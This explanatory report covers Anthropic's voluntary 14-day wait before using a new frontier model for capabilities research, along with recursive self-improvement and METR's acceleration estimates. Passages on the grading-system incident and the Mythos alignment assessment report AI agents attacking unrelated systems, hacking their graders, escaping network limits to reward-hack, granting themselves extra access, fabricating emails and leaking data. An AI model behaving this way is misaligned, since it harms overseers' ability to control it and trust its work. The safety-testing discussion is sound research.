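# Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successors

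## What Anthropic announced, and the feedback loop it is meant to slow

Under a voluntary rule, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities before using it for capabilities research. This means work aimed at making future models more capable, rather than safer or more secure. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the rule on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and called it an experiment. He also outlined legislation that would impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

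The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. Without a wait, a company can use its best model to develop the successor as soon as it is trained. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used on the next generation immediately.

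### How the loop works

A language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict text. Software shows it passages and adjusts the weights whenever its prediction is wrong. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can run much like the finished model.

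Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. It often begins well before any release. A frontier model, meaning a model at or beyond the most capable level reached so far, may therefore be one that nobody outside the company has tried.

The company's researchers then give the model work they used to do themselves. It writes and debugs training code, sets up and runs experiments to test whether changes to the training method help, reports the results, and generates or filters data for the next training run. The team tests more ideas each month, so the next model arrives sooner or is better than it otherwise would have been. That model is a stronger research assistant, and the researchers use it to develop its own successor.

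*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, divides this feedback loop into three links. First, a more capable model supplies more research labour. Second, that labour adds to the total research effort, though perhaps not by much, because experiments need computing power ("compute") as well as ideas, and a thousand researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them. Third, more effort yields a more capable model, but further improvements get harder because the easy discoveries come first. With compute held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in the model adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Otherwise, AI research goes faster than it used to but does not keep accelerating.

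The 14-day wait acts on the first of these links by keeping the new model's extra ability from adding to the labour available for capabilities research. Older models remain in use, so research continues at the speed they allow.

RSI comes in degrees, and much of it is unremarkable. In mild forms, a model writes some code for the chips that will train its successor, or filters junk out of the training data, while people make all the important decisions. In full RSI, which does not exist yet, models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei wrote in the November essay that models could become "capable of it in the near future", The Straits Times reported.

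Writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean different things, which causes confusion. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes three stages: people do the research with AI helping, AI does most of it under human supervision, and AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. Parekh calls only the last stage RSI and says the industry is in the second. Amodei uses the term for the whole range, defining it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded the announcement, as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". By that definition, RSI is already under way, and the open questions are how strong it is and how fast it is growing.

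### How much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy and paste, and climbed faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer stretches. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The figure also covers only code, which is just one of the things needed to build a better model.

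On 5 November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, published a more direct measurement of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether the growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

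METR had unusual access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to its unreleased models.

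METR based its main estimate on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that models of different generations can be compared. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers. METR says that drop could have two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent climb look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall judgement, which not all of its staff shared, was that Anthropic is probably improving its models on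 well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or near 3 would not surprise it.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's recent internal models raise the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. These models make it hard to sustain the reading that someone could take from the public models alone, of one jump at the model called Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is slight evidence against the worry that the team found what it was looking for.

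The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, traditionally the main driver of better models. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. The public can partly inspect the benchmark trend but has to take METR's explanation of it on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster.

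Several smaller points also affect how much weight to give the assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Scores on the benchmarks are nearing the maximum, which leaves less room to measure improvement. The benchmarks also consist of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so a doubling on them does not necessarily mean a doubling on the messier work that makes up much of research.

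Anthropic had been more modest in its public risk report of August, where it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public report's "less than two" was accurate but would have given readers the wrong impression.

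The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated once Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the change to automation. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but adds that those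 models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra uses simple arithmetic to show that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

A model's capability can be treated as its training compute multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use that compute. The growth rate of capability is then the sum of the growth rates of these two factors. If total growth doubles while compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply the whole increase, so their growth rate must more than double. If methods and compute contributed equally at the start, growth in methods would have to triple. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

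New methods in turn come from labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With experiment compute unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour over time. Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold, calls the figure very uncertain, and notes that it is close to the twelvefold uplift Anthropic staff report informally. The agreement is suggestive but not strong evidence, because such self-reports are easy to inflate and a different assumption about the importance of experiment compute would change the answer considerably.

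In Cotra's picture, each researcher experiences ten working days for every day that passes outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve.

Davidson draws a more cautious conclusion from the same assessment. The link from better models to more research labour looks much stronger to him than before, but the link from labour to total research effort looks only slightly stronger. He thinks the past year is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but cannot be used to test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely and "could still go either way". METR saw no significant bottleneck over the coming year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

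None of this amounts to full RSI. Chan and Huamani quote METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. But the "signs of life" that Anthropic's researchers described to METR suggested to the assessors that such contributions could come soon.

### From an open letter to a waiting period

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies publicly asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances. They complained that nobody could bring about a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown as such. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI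 and Meta AI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

On 12 September, while METR's staff were working inside his company, Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for coming to support a slowdown. The first was RSI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over computers across the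 internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the time. He thinks the objection was fair in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, but no longer holds because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on that research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

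The second essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and the 14-day wait is Anthropic's first voluntary version of that limit. Amodei still rejects an outright pause in the essay, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He is counting on a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practice attracts recruits and customers until the others copy it. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he should stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85 kilometres an hour in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

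## What the rule covers: which models, from what date and for which work

Amodei stated the rule in one sentence of his November essay, which the blogger Manton Reece reproduced in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026). It applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". For the first 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". In the preceding sentence, which Häggström quotes, Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step towards a speed limit". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, has said that safety and security work is exempt.

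Anthropic has published little else about the rule's scope, and paraphrases already change its meaning. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, describe the longer wait that Amodei wants in law as a delay before a company deploys a model for internal AI research and development, and they call Anthropic's rule a 14-day version of it. That description also covers safety research, which Anthropic does not intend to delay. Under Anthropic's wording, every department could use a new model from the day its training ends, as long as nobody uses it to make later models more capable.

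### Which models trigger the wait

"The frontier" could mean Anthropic's own best model or the best model anywhere, and the difference matters whenever Anthropic is behind. Suppose a rival's best model scores 170 on some capability index, Anthropic's best scores 160, and Anthropic trains a new one that scores 165. If the frontier is industry-wide, the new model does not advance it, and Anthropic could use it to develop a successor the same day. But the model would still be a better research assistant than any Anthropic's researchers had before, and the wait is meant to hold back that kind of sudden gain. The rule therefore makes more sense if it refers to Anthropic's own frontier. That reading is also more practical. Leading companies use unreleased models internally, so Anthropic cannot know where the industry's frontier is.

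The sentence announcing the voluntary rule doesn't say how much better a new model must be for the wait to apply, whereas Amodei's outline for legislation would cover only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Taken literally, the voluntary rule covers any model even slightly better than the last one. Anthropic has not said whether it means this literally, and commentators have made different assumptions about how often a wait would apply. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, models the proposed legal wait as if it applied to every incremental improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Häggström, estimating how much time the 14-day rule would gain, counts one wait for each new generation of Claude.

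These assumptions lead to very different rules. A company might train a new generation of model every six months and improve it every two weeks in between. If only new generations trigger the wait, its researchers go without the newest model for 14 days out of about 182, or roughly 8% of the time, and get each later improvement as soon as it is ready. If every improvement triggers the wait, they always work with a model at least two weeks behind the company's best.

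A new model can also improve in some ways and not others. It may be much better at mathematics but no better at running experiments, or it may match its predecessor at everything while costing a tenth as much to run. On a plain reading, the rule does not cover the cheaper model, because it would not advance the frontier of capabilities in any ordinary sense. Yet a company could run ten copies of it for the price of one copy of its predecessor, and the amount of research labour AI supplies depends on the number of copies as well as on how good each one is.

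Anthropic currently decides for itself whether a model qualifies. It has not said which benchmark, score or person would settle a doubtful case. AECI, the in-house index on which METR based its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, would be an obvious measure, but Anthropic has not said that it will use it. Staff would also have to test a model before they knew its score, and slow testing could take up much of the 14 days. Anthropic has not said whether it will treat a new model as covered until the results come in, or as free to use until they show that the rule applies.

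### When the 14 days begin

The 14-day wait starts when training ends, but a modern language model's training has no single end point. After pretraining, engineers may run several versions of the later stages from the same checkpoint and keep the best. They may also keep training a model after colleagues have started to use it, and researchers could use any of the checkpoints before training is over.

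An invented timetable shows how much the choice of date matters. Suppose pretraining ends on 1 March, reinforcement learning ends on 30 April, and most staff get access on 10 May.

| If the clock starts when... | Start | Capabilities research may begin after |
|---|---|---|
| pretraining ends | 1 March | 15 March |
| the last training stage ends | 30 April | 14 May |
| most employees can use the model | 10 May | 24 May |

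If the wait started at the end of pretraining, it would end more than six weeks before the model was finished, so the model that researchers studied during the wait would differ a good deal from the one they later put to work. Starting from the last training stage avoids this and seems the most natural reading of "after training", but Anthropic would have to know that a stage is the last. The date of staff access has the advantage that METR has already used it. According to Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, METR's assessment plots Anthropic's internal models by the date when most employees could use them. But a small research team might get a model before everyone else, so a rule based on that date would also have to bar earlier use.

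Amodei's sentence restricts what Anthropic does in the 14 days after training but does not mention the weeks before. In the invented timetable, a checkpoint from the middle of April may already be better than every earlier model. Read very literally, the sentence would let researchers use that checkpoint to work on the successor, stop on 30 April and start again on 14 May. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends this. Amodei defends the wait as a way to prevent "the tightest version of the RSI loop", in which a new model starts improving the next one at once, and a researcher with an unfinished checkpoint could run an even tighter loop.

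Still, the case is plausible. The earliest internal model in Brinton's comparison, drawn from METR's chart, is dated to late February and labeled "Mythos Pre Early". The label suggests that most of Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos before the model was finished. If so, a rule that covers only finished models would miss some of the most important internal use.

It is also unclear when the rule will first take effect. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next generation from November to January, and will delay it further if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, and the later stages take more time. If the rule covers only new generations, the first 14-day wait could therefore be well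 into 2027. If it also covers improved versions of existing models, the first wait could come at any time.

### Which work the rule bars

The rule forbids research "aimed at" improving the capabilities of future models, so whether it covers a task depends on the task's purpose, which is sometimes hard to classify. For example, using AI to speed up chip operations or write data-filtering code helps to produce better models, but Amodei calls these uses "mundane and unremarkable" in a passage of the essay that Häggström quotes. He is explaining why a law should not treat every use of AI in AI development alike, and he does not say how the 14-day rule deals with such tasks.

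Anthropic has not published a list of barred and permitted tasks. The sorting below is an inference from the announced wording and from McCandlish's exemption for safety and security.

| Task given to the new model | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a new training algorithm | Barred | The purpose is a more capable successor |
| Running trial experiments to choose settings for the next pretraining run | Barred | This is everyday capabilities research, even if people make the final choice |
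| Writing practice problems for the successor's reinforcement learning | Unclear, probably barred | The purpose is capability, but Anthropic might class the bulk production of data as engineering and not research |
| Writing code that filters junk out of training data | Unclear | Cleaner data makes a better model, yet Amodei counts this among the mundane uses |
| Speeding up the code that runs on the company's chips | Unclear | The same improvement can cut the cost of serving customers and stretch the next training run |
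| Making the successor follow instructions more reliably | Unclear | Researchers can describe this as alignment or as a better product, and it is both |
| Building a harder test of a model's research skills | Unclear | The test helps to reveal danger, and it also shows capabilities researchers which of their methods work |
| Testing the new model for deception | Allowed | This is safety research |
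| Building classifiers that detect misuse | Allowed | This is safety work, even though it helps Anthropic to release a product |
| Finding and patching flaws in the company's own systems | Allowed | This is security work |
| Writing billing software or drafting office documents | Allowed | This is not research on future models |

A test based on purpose can treat the same work differently, as with code for AI chips. If the new model makes that code run 10% faster, the next training run gets 10% more computation from the same chips, whatever the engineer intended. But the engineer would have complied with the rule if the aim was to make Claude cheaper for customers, and broken it if the aim was to help the next training run.

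A test based on effect would have the opposite fault of being too broad, because almost everything an AI company does helps the next model to some degree. Better billing software brings in money for chips, and a model that drafts a researcher's emails frees an hour for experiments. A rule against everything that contributes to a more capable successor would come close to banning all use of the new model. Anthropic has chosen the narrower test, which restricts its work less but leaves a good deal to the judgement of the people doing it.

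Safety research makes that judgement harder because its results are useful for other things. Suppose that on day three of a wait, a safety team uses the new model to find out why an older one cheats on programming tasks, and the new model traces the problem to a flaw in how the training software awards points. Fixing the flaw would make the successor more honest and better at programming. McCandlish's exemption plainly covers the investigation, but it is less clear whether the capabilities team may have the fix immediately or must wait until the 14 days are over. The same doubt applies to any data, code or advice from the new model's exempt work that someone later finds useful for training.

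Such cases may become more common because Anthropic is moving capabilities researchers into safety. Constantin reports that more than 100 additional technical staff, including several of the most senior capabilities leaders, are joining the alignment, security and safeguards teams. Since the rule depends on the type of work rather than who does it, all of them can use a new model from the first day for anything that counts as safety or security. They will know better than most how to turn a safety finding into a better training method.

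The rule restricts only Anthropic. If the company released a model within 14 days of training it, customers, including other AI developers, could immediately use it for AI research. This is mostly theoretical for now, because Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve.

During the wait, the team building the successor keeps using the older model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind the new one. Reece thinks that 14 days, though short, would effectively limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement. He accepts AI as a tool for developing models but thinks it should not run in a loop that speeds up without review. The rule only partly addresses this concern, because it puts a gap between turns of the loop but does not require anybody to review the new model during the gap or approve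 its use afterwards.

### What it means to call the wait an experiment

Amodei uses the word "experiment", and Parekh reads the voluntary steps in the essay as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei describes them as first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed legislation, which the company hopes "to formalize over time", so they are not yet formal policy. The only change he has mentioned is a possible increase in the number of days, reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (Reuters, 2026).

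Anthropic has not said publicly what question the 14-day wait would answer as a scientific experiment, how it would determine the answer, or when the rule will end. It could count the problems that researchers find between the eighth day and the fourteenth, and extend the period if they are still finding serious ones. It could also record how often staff ask whether a task is permitted, which would show where the wording needs work. Lifland sees some value in the rule as practice in this way of pacing. But his estimate of how much it would delay advanced AI assumes that Anthropic follows it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, which the company has not promised to do.

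### The choices behind any waiting rule

On 11 November, nineteen days before the announcement, Anna Wang posted a similar proposal on the forum LessWrong, titled *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026). Writing in a personal capacity, she proposed that developers test every new model for a fixed minimum period before using it internally, and she listed the choices such a rule involves. Anthropic has disclosed two of its own choices, which are to count calendar days and to block only capabilities research. It has not said which checkpoint starts the wait, how it compares one model with another or whether it allows exceptions in an emergency.

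A wait can last for a set time or until the developer meets some condition, such as passing a set of safety tests. A condition makes the wait depend on what researchers learn. If they found something alarming on the thirteenth day, the model would stay out of use until they had dealt with it. Under a rule based only on dates, it would become available the next day, though Anthropic could still choose to hold it back. But somebody has to decide whether the developer has met a condition, which leaves much more room for dispute than a date does. Lifland thinks contested judgements like this are unavoidable when a government blocks models for being too risky, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them.

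Wang would have a legislature set the wait in calendar days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. She expects the number to grow because problems in more capable models take longer to appear. Her examples are how swarms of AI agents behave, how models behave on very long tasks, and how models behave when they carry memories from one task to another. Anthropic's 14-day wait is near the bottom of her range.

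In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and a co-author (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) consider rules that would make the models used for AI research lag by some number of months, measured by either age or ability. A lag based on age would keep every recent model out of AI research, however weak, while a lag based on ability would let a company use a model it trained yesterday if it was no better than the ones the company had when the lag period began. They also consider a freeze, under which a company could never use models above a chosen level of capability for AI research. Anthropic's rule combines elements of these, since a model's ability determines whether it is covered and after that only the time elapsed matters.

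A rule could delay a model's public release, its internal use or the training of later checkpoints. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. It cites Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public for months as an example of delaying release alone. The 14-day rule restricts internal use only in part.

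Wang would go further and bar every internal use except safety testing. Her rule is easier to apply, since nobody has to decide whether faster chip code counts as capabilities research. But it would also bar using the model to work on billing software and even to patch security flaws, which Anthropic's exemption allows from the first day. For a company that relies on AI for most of its programming, that is a far larger sacrifice than going without the new model for one kind of research.

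She would still let developers keep training the model during the wait, for two reasons. If every checkpoint taken out for testing halted the training run, developers would take out fewer of them, and testers would see less. Delaying training would also let new ideas accumulate unused, so that progress would jump once the delay ended, an effect known as an overhang. Anthropic's wording seems to allow further training too, because continuing to train a model is different from applying it to research. But companies often have a model grade answers or write exercises as part of training. If the new model does this for its own next version, Anthropic would have to decide whether that version is a "future" model.

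Wang lists three checkpoints that could start the clock: the first, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the one the company ends up using. Starting with the first is easy for the developer, but the wait may end before the model has acquired the abilities that make it worrying. Starting with the final one means that researchers study the same model the company will use, but every last-minute change restarts the full wait. The "similar enough" option avoids restarting the clock for trivial changes, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Wang prefers to give each checkpoint its own clock, which starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. The clock then starts on a definite date rather than at the end of training, which is vague.

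Wang's test for which models to cover also addresses the problem that small advances could add up without triggering a wait if Anthropic required one only after a large advance. Suppose a wait applied only to a model at least five points better than its predecessor, and a company improved its model three points at a time. No single step would trigger the rule, even after ten steps had added thirty points. Wang compares each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so the second step, at six points, would trigger it. Once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than that model, her rule covers the checkpoint's whole model family. A developer who wrongly claimed that a family was exempt would face a penalty, and models below an absolute level of capability would never have to wait.

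Two other writers would make internal use depend on public release instead. Brinton wants companies to use only publicly released models for internal research and development. He calculates that between late February and late September, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five AECI points ahead of its best public one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. He would still give companies time to build safeguards before release and let them make the public version refuse advanced AI research. He argues that a company that does not trust its monitoring to catch a member of the public misusing a model has even less reason to trust that monitoring inside the data centre where the model is building its successor.

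Anthropic's current pause on general releases shows how much Patel's version differs from the company's own rule. Patel's waiting period would not start during the pause, so a new frontier model would stay out of capabilities research until 90 days after the pause ended. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic could use the same model for that research on the fifteenth day, while it was still unavailable to the public. Patel's version would give the company a strong reason to finish its safeguards, but also a reason to release a model sooner than it should.

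A rule may also need an exception for emergencies. Wang gives the example of a harmful model that is already causing damage when its developer has just trained a corrected version that could counter it. She would let the auditor authorise early use of one named checkpoint for that incident only, and have a standards body or the legislature confirm or revoke the decision soon afterwards. Anthropic has announced no emergency procedure, but it would hardly need one in this case, because countering a harmful model is security work, which is exempt. A sudden advance by a competitor would be a different sort of emergency. Anthropic could suspend the wait without a special clause because the wait is voluntary, but it has not said what would lead it to do so.

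## What researchers can learn about a new model in two weeks

Amodei's second reason for the wait, in the passage Reece reproduced, is that it gives people longer to examine a model before it helps build its successor. A flaw they miss could spread, because a model that writes training code or practice problems for its successor can put mistakes into them. Patel also worries that a group of AI agents might deliberately poison the training data for future models, or leave backdoors in the sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments meant to contain them.

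Fourteen calendar days include ten working days. Automated tests can run on weekends, but people still have to design them, read the results and decide what to do.

### What the study consists of

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The model attempts tasks with known answers or automatic scoring, such as breaking into a practice network or making a training program run faster. Testers have to give it good tools and repeated attempts, because a poor set-up makes a model look weaker than it is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of AI companies' published safety policies, finds that the policies commonly include this effort to avoid underestimating a model.

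An alignment assessment examines whether the model tends to deceive people, sabotage work or disregard instructions. Anthropic describes one in detail in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026.

Much of the early evidence came from training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of the model at work during reinforcement learning. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers reviewed the results at many points during training. Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the work as intended. The model tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. More broadly,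 in about 0.2% of episodes it gave itself more access to its computer environment than it was supposed to have. Researchers can do this kind of review during training, so it doesn't depend on a wait afterwards.

Other tests put the model in situations built to expose a particular fault. In one, a user asks it to forward an email that does not exist. It should ask the user what to do, but a model that cheats writes a new email and forwards that. Mythos Preview cheated less often than its predecessors on this test and on a similar one with impossible programming tasks.

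The broadest part of the assessment was an automated audit of 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions. In each session, an investigator model probed the model under study. The investigator could invent users, supply fake tool results and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then scored the behaviour on several dozen scales, including deception of users, reckless use of tools and willingness to help another AI copy itself to an unauthorised server. In some sessions, the model under study had real tools on isolated computers, with copies of Anthropic's own code.

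Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. They might find signs that a model has recognised a test even though it never mentions this in its answers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of safety targets that the company has completed or changed, warned that applying these techniques to new frontier models was "at risk of taking longer than initial release dates". By October, though, every recent system card contained some interpretability evidence, so at least part of the work is finished in time.

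Automation has saved a great deal of time in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic built a program that searches for ways past its misuse classifiers and compared it with people who had taken part in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Across eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, the program beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. The program took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. But the exercise tested filters against misuse by outsiders, so it shows little about whether a model will behave well when a research team gives it the successor's training code.

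Security work depends on what the other tests find. In early internal use, versions of Mythos Preview very occasionally shared confidential information with colleagues through web pages that outsiders could also open. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in the transcripts and added filters to stop the leaks.

### How much time evaluators have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long outside evaluators had to test models, as disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports up to the spring of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the initial research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Many evaluators never disclosed how long they had, so the figures may not be typical.

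| Model | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
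| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Google appears on the list only with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in 2024.

By these standards 14 days is generous, but the evaluators did not choose their deadlines, and release dates may have left no time for longer tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most testing methods, which is twice Anthropic's wait.

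One case on the list comes close to a trial of the two-week period. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after the first delivery, and Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. Anthropic's own staff would start from a better position, with their tools ready and full access to the training records. Even so, while two weeks is ample for running an existing test, it may be far too short for inventing one for a new kind of behaviour.

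### What Anthropic already required before internal use

The 14-day wait is much longer than the 24-hour review that Mythos Preview went through before Anthropic's staff could use it. According to *Section 4a*, part of an unofficial online guide to the system card, that review was the company's first of its kind. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 assessments in parallel before the model became available in agentic tools, which let a model carry out tasks by itself. The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and the first early version went into internal use on 24 February. Anthropic planned to repeat and improve the process for later models.

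Anthropic's published goals allowed internal use to begin before a full alignment audit was finished. In the version in force until October, the company promised to finish an audit before publicly releasing any significantly more capable model. For a model that stayed inside the company, it promised one only "within a reasonable period of time" after internal use began, and only if the model could pose notable new risks. That category included models that did large-scale, fully autonomous research and were significantly more capable than earlier ones. The responsible scaling officer could approve temporary use in the meantime and, by the company's account, usually would. Staff then had to finish the audit and ask for a second approval.

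Anthropic retired this goal on 19 October, six weeks before it announced the 14-day wait, saying it wanted to reconsider which alignment goals work best. It may still follow the same procedure internally.

The new rule raises the minimum wait for capabilities research from about a day to two weeks. It adds no wait for any other use, so billing staff and security engineers could still receive the next model after a one-day review, if Anthropic keeps that practice.

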